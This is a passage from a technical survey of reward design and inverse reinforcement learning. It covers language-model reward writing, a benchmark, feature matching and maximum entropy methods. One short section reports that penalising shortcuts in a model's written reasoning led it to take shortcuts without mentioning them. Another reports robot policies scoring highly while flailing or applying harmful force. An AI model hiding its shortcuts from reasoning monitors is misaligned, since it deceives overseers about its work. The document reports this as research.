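Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning procedure produces in environment $M$ under reward $R$, and $F$ is the designer's score for that policy. The best reward in this sense depends on the learning procedure, so a reward can be good for one algorithm and useless for another, as Booth and colleagues found.

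Singh and colleagues tried every candidate reward function in a small set. Later researchers either used evolutionary search over small programs, which needed many evaluations, or tuned the weights of terms that a person had already chosen. Language models made it practical to search over arbitrary code, because they can write a plausible reward from a description of the task on the first attempt.

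Eureka, published in 2024, introduced a procedure that later methods followed. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions in Python. The system trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. It then shows the language model how each term of that reward changed during training and prompts it for a better version. In one run, where a robot arm had to press a button, the model wrote eight rewards, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model a summary of its terms for reaching, pressing and centring, and the model used this to revise the code.

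Two other early systems used human feedback. In Text2Reward, also from 2024, a person watches videos of the trained robot and types comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward. REvolve, from 2025, was designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People compare pairs of videos, and the system turns their choices into ratings like those used in chess. It also keeps several populations of rewards, rather than only the current best, and mutates and combines the better ones.

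The news at the time was that a language model could write better reward functions than people could. By late 2026, many systems used language models to write rewards, but each was tested differently, and it was hard to tell which parts of them helped.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

The benchmark compares six of these systems on 21 simulated robotics tasks, from opening a drawer to brushing someone's teeth. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six. Five systems trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, trained only four, which made it perform worse, but by less than the difference in computing might suggest.

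REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth, a humanoid robot walking and crawling. Otherwise no system consistently beat the others. The researchers replaced REvolve's human judgements with an automatic score in these tests, so the result supports its search method but does not show how much its human feedback helps.

Five of the six systems had access to some form of the benchmark's own score during the search. On most tasks, four of them ranked candidates by the reference reward, the one already written for the environment. So these systems automate the work of making a reward easy to learn from, but a person still has to decide what counts as success. RDA avoids this by using a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to rate frames from a video of the robot.

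The researchers then tested 30 separate design choices by switching each one on in up to three of the systems, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by whether the robot succeeded at the task
- letting the language model see its last four turns

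The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. Some of them sound obviously useful, such as adding advice on reward engineering to the prompt or showing the model the simulator's source code. The researchers had thought of several of the unsuccessful ideas themselves.

Repeating the loop also brought diminishing returns. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. The search found rewards that trained better policies, but those rewards generally didn't get closer to the reference reward, which a person had written. Over five rounds, the distance from each round's best reward to the reference, measured in a way that ignores potential shaping, fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, and rose in ten. This distance also had almost no relation to how well the policies did.

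Finally, the researchers built two new recipes by starting from RDA and changing one thing at a time. After 24 attempts on four tasks, they had a version, ERA-U, that raised the success rate on those tasks by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second recipe, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks rewards by the reference reward instead of the vision-language model's rating. With the same number of training runs as the other systems, ERA-S came first overall and ERA-U second, and excluding the development tasks did not change the order. The researchers present this as evidence that simple choices can help a lot, and expect further search to find something much better.

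All of this is still trial-and-error design, though it is faster. Each group of tasks used a single learning algorithm with fixed settings, so the rewards may well be overfit to that algorithm in the way Booth and colleagues describe. The benchmark didn't test whether the rewards work with a different algorithm.

### High scores for strange behaviour

To check whether high-scoring robots were doing what people wanted, two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated how fully the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark score on the simpler robot-arm tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 on the patient-care tasks and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks.

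Among 67 clips of the humanoid, nine scored above 75% of the reference reward, but the robots in them flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. These clips show that the reference reward does not distinguish walking from flailing. The researchers confirmed this with hand-written controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place and scored about as well. The nine clips don't show that a higher score makes a gait stranger, because the raters gave nearly every humanoid clip the lowest mark for naturalness, including those that scored badly.

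In the task of scratching a patient's itch, one harmful policy scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Neither a person nor a vision-language model can see force in a video, which matters for systems like RDA that depend on such a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the vision-language model's ratings of the best policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

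Two raters are too few to establish what people in general would call natural. Both also knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which system had produced each clip. They had only about two dozen clips in common, so most ratings are one person's opinion. On those shared clips, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The finding about the humanoid is more reliable than these numbers suggest, since few people would describe hopping backwards as walking. The ratings for the robot arms are less certain, and the raters were often not confident about them. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips with high marks for completion had low marks for naturalness.

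### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

A reward can also go wrong because the designer attaches it to the wrong thing. Large language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to see how the model reached its result. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning.

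Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall was not evidence that the model had become more diligent. A model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. A developer who looked for shortcuts only by reading the reasoning would have thought the training was working. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

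## Inferring rewards by making the expert look best

The earliest machine-learning algorithms for inferring a reward look for one under which the expert's behaviour scores better than the alternatives. Many rewards meet this condition if the expert is perfect, but there may be no useful one that does if the expert is imperfect.

### When a policy is optimal

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started with the easiest case. The observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's action in every state, and the reward depends only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy

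$$V=R+\gamma P_\pi V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. The immediate reward drops out of this comparison because it is the same for every action. In symbols, $P_\pi V\ge P_a V$ in every state and for every action $a$, and substituting for $V$ gives

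$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

The observer knows everything here except $R$, so this is a list of linear inequalities on the reward, one for each state and alternative action. A grid of 256 squares with five actions gives 1,024 inequalities.

The country road gives only one inequality, because the driver has a choice only behind a lorry. Suppose reward depends only on the state, so overtaking carries no penalty, and the expert always overtakes. Overtaking reaches open road with probability 0.8 and otherwise has the same result as following, so the inequality is $0.8\,(V_{\text{open}}-V_{\text{lorry}})\ge 0$. With γ = 0.9, the difference in value is $(R_{\text{open}}-R_{\text{lorry}})/0.91$. The expert's policy is therefore optimal whenever the reward on open road is at least as high as the reward behind a lorry.

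A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, on this road and in every other problem, because it makes all policies equally good, including the expert's. Any other constant reward works too. The inequalities rule out some rewards but don't narrow them down to one.

### The linear program

To select one, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The expert's action should beat the next best action by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small. Their optimisation problem is to maximise

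$$\sum_s\min_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big[(P_\pi(s)-P_a(s))(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\big]\;-\;\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

subject to the inequalities above and to $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$, where $P(s)$ is the row of the matrix for state $s$. Without the limit $R_{\max}$, one could widen the margin forever by doubling the reward. The number λ sets the penalty on large rewards, and this kind of penalty tends to leave most states with a reward of exactly zero. The whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

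On the country road with $R_{\max}=1$, the quantity to maximise is about

$$0.88\,(R_{\text{open}}-R_{\text{lorry}})-\lambda\,(|R_{\text{open}}|+|R_{\text{lorry}}|)$$

If λ is below 0.88, the best choice is 1 for open road and −1 for following. Without the cost of overtaking, the true rewards are 1 and 0. The program has doubled them and subtracted 1, which doesn't change how an agent should drive. If λ is above 0.88, the best choice is zero for both, which is the useless solution again. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that such a threshold always exists. They suggest searching for a λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that still carries information about the expert.

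Ng and Russell tried the program on a small grid with a reward in only one square. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how the estimated reward became simpler as they raised λ. Zhu and colleagues report results for a larger, 16-by-16 grid where one move in ten goes in a random direction. The inferred reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, whereas a random guess would score about 0. The best policy for this inferred reward matched the expert's in 94% of squares, and the computation took 1.65 seconds.

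Ng and Russell also tested mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Position and speed vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states and inequalities. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features of the car's position and checked the inequalities at a sample of states. A weighted sum may be unable to satisfy all of them, so this version allows violations. It counts them double, as Martin notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The inferred reward captured the main structure of the true one, which distinguishes the goal from the rest of the track.

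The wide margin is one heuristic among others. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) takes a policy that is almost certainly worse than the expert's, such as acting at random, and picks the reward with the largest gap between the two policies. In that paper, a small number of recordings of the worse policy was enough to avoid the zero reward.

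### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

An observer rarely knows what the expert would do in every state. Ng and Russell's last algorithm needs only recordings, and compares the expert with policies that the algorithm itself has trained. Abbeel and Ng developed this idea into a method with a guarantee. It requires a list of features, and a model of the environment good enough to train an optimal policy for any weights on them. The steps are:

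1. Add up the discounted features in each of the expert's recordings and average the totals. This estimates the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$.
2. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, $\mu_0$.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is no more than a chosen tolerance, ε.
5. Otherwise, train an optimal policy for those weights, add its feature expectations to the list and go back to step 3.

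Step 3 solves

$$\max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\;\min_j\; w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu_j)$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the length of the weight vector. This is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. Here one group is the expert alone and the other is all the policies found so far.

For example, suppose the features are time in the right-hand lane and time spent too close to the car in front. The expert's feature expectations are (8, 1) and the first policy's are (2, 4). With only one policy to compare with the expert, the best weights point from that policy's feature expectations to the expert's, in the direction (6, −3). Scaled to length 1, they are (0.89, −0.45). The expert scores 6.71 under these weights and the first policy scores 0.

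This is a sensible first guess, since it rewards the right-hand lane and penalises tailgating. Suppose training on it produces a policy with feature expectations (9, 2). The new policy scores 7.16, which is higher than the expert's score, because under these weights the reward for extra time in the lane exceeds the penalty for extra tailgating. The next weights have to make the expert score higher than both policies.

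The projection variant finds the weights without a quadratic programming solver. It keeps a running point, which starts at (2, 4) in the example. After each round, it draws a line from the running point to the newest policy and moves to the point on that line closest to the expert. The next weights point from there to the expert. In the example, the running point moves 91% of the way along the line, to (8.34, 2.19), and its distance from the expert falls from 6.71 to 1.24. The original max-margin version would get the same answer at this stage, but the two can differ once there are three policies, because the max-margin version searches every blend of all the policies so far, while the projection variant only blends its running point with the newest policy.

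The new weights point in the direction (−0.34, −1.19), so they penalise time in the right-hand lane, which the first guess rewarded. The expert hasn't changed, but the running point already has slightly more time in that lane than the expert does, and the weights only give the direction of the correction.

An agent can achieve (8.34, 2.19) by tossing a weighted coin before each drive, using the new policy 91% of the time and the first policy otherwise. The drawback is that one drive in eleven uses the policy that tailgates most. As an alternative, Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person inspect the trained policies and choose one. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, later showed how to convert any such mixture of policies into a single policy with the same value. This policy randomises its action in each state, so it needs no coin toss at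 the start.

### Why the true weights need not be recovered

Suppose the algorithm ends with a policy π whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. Let $w^*$ be the true weights. Abbeel and Ng assume that their absolute values add up to at most 1, so the length of $w^*$ is also at most 1. The difference in value between the two policies, measured by the true reward, is then

$$|w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

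The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The proof depends only on the length of $w^*$, so it holds for every admissible set of weights. In the example, the mixture is 1.24 from the expert, so it can't lose more than 1.24. It loses 1.19 if the expert cares only about tailgating and gains 0.34 if the expert cares only about the right-hand lane.

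The expert doesn't have to be optimal for this to work, but the features have to cover what the expert cares about. If part of the true reward depends on something the features leave out, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest value of that part, and no amount of extra data corrects this.

A policy that matches the expert also copies the expert's faults. A designer who knows whether each weight is positive or negative can do better. For example, a policy with feature expectations (9, 0.5) beats an expert with (8, 1) under any reward that favours the right-hand lane and penalises tailgating, whatever the exact weights. Syed and colleagues search for such policies by flipping the sign of undesirable features, then maximising the smallest improvement over the expert across all features. The result is never worse than the expert, apart from estimation error, and can be much better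 if the expert is poor. They also write the task as one linear program, which in their experiments ran up to a hundred times faster than an earlier method of this kind.

### How many demonstrations

The algorithm has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings, and Abbeel and Ng prove how many are enough. With $k$ features, the policy's value is within ε of the expert's with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recordings $m$ satisfies

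$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 20 features, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 4,000 × ln 800, or about 26,700 recordings. This tolerance isn't strict, since ε = 1 is a tenth of the largest possible return, which is 10 because rewards in this setting are at most 1 per step. Halving ε would quadruple the number of recordings. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger map doesn't by itself require more recordings.

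The bound is so high because it covers the worst case. It assumes nothing about how much the expert's drives vary, and it requires all 20 estimates to be accurate at the same time, each to within about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10.

The experiments needed far fewer recordings than the formula requires. In the first, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with 30% of its moves going in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 blocks, gave a reward to a few of them, and used one feature per block. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 100,000 recordings. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few, and needed even fewer when it was given the locations of the rewarded blocks.

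They compared this with three simple ways of copying actions. The first repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the recordings, and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more recordings because the grid has 16,384 squares. The other two learned one rule for choosing actions in each block, which helped at first, but they never reached the expert's level because the expert's policy varies within a block. The comparison somewhat favours inverse reinforcement learning, because its features fitted the true reward exactly and it used the grid's transition probabilities, which the copying methods didn't.

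On the grid, the projection variant converged slightly faster than the max-margin variant. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues later identified the projection variant as a known method of convex optimisation in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019). *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives the max-margin variant the better theoretical convergence rate. It also says that Abbeel and Ng observed the max-margin variant converging faster in practice, but Abbeel and Ng reported the opposite.

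### Five ways to drive

The second experiment used a simulated motorway on which the car always travels faster than the traffic. The car can steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, and the algorithm used 15 features describing the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, a person looked through the trained policies and picked one.

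| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

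In every case the learned policy drove in recognisably the same style as the demonstrator. There was no true reward to measure it against, and a person chose each policy by eye, so the evidence is mostly that the driving looked similar. The match wasn't always close. The demonstrator who tried to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy.

The learned weights generally make sense, but reading them as the driver's preferences would be misleading. In the last style, the demonstrator ignored other cars, yet the weight on collisions is slightly positive. In the first, the demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left, but the weights on the two lanes are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

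### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching compares policies within one environment. A robot that plans routes across open country faces a new map each time, and its designers want weights that work on every map. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) describes how to learn these weights from paths an expert has drawn on several maps, which may have different starting points and goals.

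They require the expert's path to score better than every other path, by a margin that grows with how different the other path is. A simple measure of difference, $L$, is the number of map squares on the other path that the expert didn't visit. If $f$ is a path's feature totals, the condition for the expert's path $y_E$ and any other path $y$ is

$$w\cdot f(y_E)+\zeta\;\ge\;w\cdot f(y)+L(y)$$

The more a path differs from the expert's, the larger the margin by which it must score worse. The slack ζ lets the expert's path miss this margin, and the method looks for small weights that need little slack. In each round, it needs only a fast route planner to find the best path under the current weights plus a bonus for squares the expert avoided. It then adjusts the weights to favour the features of the expert's path over those of the planned one.

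In one test, Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner on a single path drawn on a satellite image. It followed roads on a new part of the map if the path had followed a road, and kept to the trees if the path had stayed among them. On a second set of maps, made with a laser scanner, they compared the method with two others. The first, a classifier that predicted the expert's next step, was right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor paths. For the second, a trainer labelled areas of the map as low, medium or high cost, and they fitted a cost function to the labels. The trainer understood the planner, revised the labels after watching the results and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. Even so, the hand-labelled costs looked right but led to significantly worse routes than maximum margin planning did.

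### An expert who isn't consistent

All the margin methods have trouble when no reward makes the expert clearly best. Suppose an expert comes to the same fork ten times, with the same destination, and goes left six times and right four. Let $d$ be the score of the left branch minus the score of the right. The six left turns are optimal only if $d \ge 0$, and the four right turns only if $d \le 0$. Ng and Russell's inequalities therefore hold for all ten choices only if $d = 0$, which leaves no margin. Zhu and colleagues warn that the linear program is likely to return the zero reward for an expert who switches between conflicting goals. They divide the recording into stretches with one goal each and infer a separate reward for each. This doesn't help with an expert who simply makes mistakes.

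Slack gives an answer for the fork, but not a very informative one. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds it to Ng and Russell's inequalities as well. Suppose the required margin is 1, and ignore the preference for small weights. The total slack for the ten choices is

$$6\max(0,\,1-d)+4\max(0,\,1+d)$$

This is smallest at $d=1$. An expert who went left all ten times would also give $d=1$, so the four right turns have no effect on the inferred reward. Squaring the slack, as Ratliff and colleagues did in their experiments, gives $d=0.2$, which depends on the split. But an agent trained on either reward goes left every time, and neither value of $d$ gives the probability that the expert will turn right at the next visit. Predicting that requires a behavioural model in which better actions are more likely but not certain, such as maximum causal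 entropy.

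## Maximum entropy and Bayesian inference of rewards

For the expert who goes left six times out of ten at the same fork, a probability model of behaviour can give the chance of a right turn on the next visit. With $d$ again as the left branch's score minus the right's, suppose the expert goes left with probability

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+1}$$

The value of $d$ that makes six left turns and four right turns most probable is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. With this value, the chance of a right turn on the next visit is 40%. An occasional bad turn lowers $d$, but it doesn't rule out every useful reward, because the model gives every action some probability. Ten left turns out of ten would make the best-fitting $d$ infinite, so the observer needs some penalty on large values.

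Real drivers are at least this inconsistent. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite earlier research on 2,517 routes taken by 102 drivers. Only 35% of those routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no route got more than eight votes, whatever the time of day or the weather. Four online map services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

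In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues give several reasons why behaviour looks uncertain to an observer. The person may know something the observer doesn't, or may choose partly at random, and the outcome of an action may depend on chance.

### From feature counts to path probabilities

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the model match the expert's feature totals. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should do the same on average for the same trips. But this requirement alone allows odd models. In one example from *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the model avoids interstates and bridges on every trip except one, when it circles the interstate for 136 miles and crosses all 12 bridges.

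They chose among the matching models using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The principle is to pick the highest-entropy distribution that fits the data, because any other choice would favour some paths without support from the data.

The formula for the probabilities follows from this. Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of a path ζ, and $\tilde f$ the expert's average totals. The problem is to maximise

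$$-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\ln P(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f,\quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$$

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Let $w$ be the multipliers for the features and $c$ the multiplier for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln P(\zeta)-1+w\cdot f_\zeta+c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}$$

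where $Z(w)$ is the sum of $e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}$ over all paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent is a weighted sum of features, so the multipliers act as the weights of a linear reward. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

For example, suppose a driver can choose routes with no bridges, one bridge or two, and crosses 0.8 bridges per trip on average. Taking the route with no bridges 60% of the time and the route with two 40% of the time would match this average, but would rule out the one-bridge route. The maximum entropy solution gives the routes probabilities of 44%, 32% and 24%, in order of increasing bridges, which corresponds to a weight of −0.30 per bridge.

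### Fitting the weights

The same weights also make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the recordings is $w\cdot\tilde f-\ln Z(w)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the weight on bridges starts at zero, the model takes each route a third of the time and averages one bridge per trip. The gradient is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the weight should fall. It stops changing at −0.30, where the counts match. When transitions aren't random, every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best value from any starting point. Because the counts match there, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the model performs as well as the expert still applies.

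Listing every path would take too long, since 20 junctions with three exits each already allow about 3.5 billion. Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's feature counts in two passes instead. The backward pass starts at the destination, which gets $Z=1$, and works back towards the start:

$$Z_{s,a}=e^{R(s,a)}Z_{s'},\qquad Z_s=\sum_a Z_{s,a},\qquad P(a\mid s)=\frac{Z_{s,a}}{Z_s}$$

Each $Z_s$ is the total weight of all paths from state $s$ to the destination, and an action's probability is its share of that total. The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the starting point and spreads it along the roads according to these action probabilities. Multiplying the expected number of visits to each road by the road's features, then summing over all roads, gives the expected feature counts for the gradient.

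### Three equal routes

Ziebart and colleagues use a small example to compare this with the action-based model of earlier work. Three routes with the same reward lead from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share the first road and then split, while route 3 leaves A on a different road.

With a reward of zero for every road, the backward pass gives $Z=2$ where routes 1 and 2 split and $Z=3$ at A. The shared road therefore gets two thirds of the probability, and each route gets one third. In the action-based model, the expert is Boltzmann-rational and chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the optimal action value and α sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. Both roads out of A lead to equally good routes, so each gets 50%. The shared road's half then splits evenly between routes 1 and 2, giving them 25% each.

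The action-based model can make the best route less likely than a worse one. Suppose route 1 has a reward 0.3 higher than each of the others. With α = 1, the action-based model gives route 1 a probability of 33% and route 3 a probability of 43%. Maximum entropy gives route 1 40% and the other two 30% each.

Giving each route one third isn't always more realistic, though. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a square they go round, most drivers would probably think of them as one route, and 50% for route 3 would be a better guess.

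### The Pittsburgh taxi study

In the same paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on real driving. They used GPS to record 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for 12 weeks, collecting over 100,000 miles of driving and about 13,000 trips. They discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind.

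The models predicted the route of each test trip from its start and destination. The hand-written alternative was expected travel time, calculated only from the length and speed of each road.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time, hand-written | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
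| Action-based, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The learned reward beat travel time by 6.4 percentage points of distance. Most of this gain came from learning the weights at all, since the action-based model with the same features was only about one point behind maximum entropy. The two models differed more in the probabilities they gave to whole routes, with an average log probability of −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-based model. If these are natural logarithms, maximum entropy made the typical route nearly three times as probable.

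The comparison with travel time doesn't show that a hand-written cost has to be worse. Travel time uses only the speed of each road, and a designer who tuned all 22 weights by hand might have done better. One learned cost was a fixed 1.4 seconds per road segment, which penalises routes made up of many short roads. A designer could easily have added this cost, but might not have thought of it.

The model also used a single set of weights for all 25 drivers, so it treated any difference in their preferences as noise. Adding the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion improved its predictions. A later version by Ziebart and colleagues with these features matched 82.6% of route distance, compared with 72.5% for predictions based on travel time.

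Probabilities over routes can also help predict where a driver is going. By Bayes' rule, a destination becomes less likely if the driver's route so far would be an inefficient way to reach it. A taxi that has driven some way west is probably not heading for the east of the city.

### When outcomes are random

Turning left in Pittsburgh reliably leads to the street on the left, but some actions, such as overtaking, can fail. When outcomes are random, the probability of a path depends on chance as well as choice. The 2008 method accounted for this by multiplying $e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}$ by the probabilities of the path's transitions, and assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

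Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which this fails. An agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives these weights:

| Path | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | $e^{1}$ | 67% |
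| Shortcut, lucky | $0.5\,e^{1}$ | 33% |
| Shortcut, unlucky | $0.5\,e^{-100}$ | almost 0% |

No agent can behave like this, because half of all shortcuts end badly, and the formula treats a lucky outcome as if the agent could choose it. An agent that took the shortcut one time in three would get an average reward of about −15.8, compared with 1 for the safe path.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which randomness counts. The entropy of whole paths includes randomness in the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy includes only the randomness in the agent's own choices:

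$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

It is "causal" because each action can depend on what has already happened but not on future states. Maximising it while matching the expert's feature expectations gives a recursive rule:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\text{soft}}(s')$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V^{\text{soft}}(s)}$$

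This is the Bellman equation with a smooth function in place of the maximum over actions. In the shortcut example, the safe path is worth 1 and the shortcut −49.5, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about $e^{-50.5}$, which is effectively zero. If nothing is random except the agent's choices, the rule gives the same path probabilities as the 2008 formula.

The gradient is again the expert's feature expectations minus the model's. Gleave and Toyer show that the method can also be derived from maximum likelihood alone, which allows a neural network to replace the linear reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to very large populations, in which each agent responds to the crowd as a whole.

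Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that the maximum causal entropy policy gives the smallest worst-case penalty to a forecaster who knows only the transition probabilities and the expert's feature expectations. The forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far, and the penalty is minus the log of the probability given to the action that occurs.

Maximum causal entropy was tested on a simulated helicopter, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering made by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. A controller optimised for the cost learned by maximum margin planning did badly, because no cost function has an optimal flight that matches the noisy ones. A controller optimised for the maximum causal entropy cost hovered better than the demonstrations did. Here the designer keeps the learned cost and discards the noise, which works if the noise really was error.

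### How the Boltzmann-rational model differs

Both models turn action values into probabilities with the same exponential formula, but they use different values. The Boltzmann-rational model uses $Q^*$, the value of an action if every later choice is optimal, even though the expert's later choices will also be noisy. The maximum causal entropy model uses a value that accounts for the expert's future randomness and includes the entropy bonus for it.

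The difference can be large. On the country road, with overtaking at a cost of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1, the models give:

| Model | Value of following | Value of overtaking | Chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 3.36 | 3.74 | 59% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 4.97 | 4.67 | 42% |

The driver has a choice only behind a lorry, so the driver can get the bonus for randomness only there. Following keeps the driver in that state, which makes it the more likely action under maximum causal entropy. Real drivers are unlikely to stay behind lorries just to have more choices later. The same effect helps in the three-route example, where it gives the shared road two thirds of the probability. If all the rewards were much larger, the bonus would matter less and the driver in both models would nearly always overtake.

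An observer who sees the driver overtake 59% of the time would therefore infer a cost of about 2 under the Boltzmann-rational model and a cost close to zero under maximum causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy has a practical advantage because, for linear rewards, its likelihood has no false peaks, while the Boltzmann-rational likelihood can have several. Ziebart and colleagues also note that the Boltzmann-rational policy has no performance guarantee. Neither point shows which model describes people better, and errors in the behavioural model can distort the inferred reward.

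### A distribution over rewards

These methods all return one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations usually contain too little information to determine a single set. In their example, the expert keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of several other states. The expert might value that state or any of the states it leads to.

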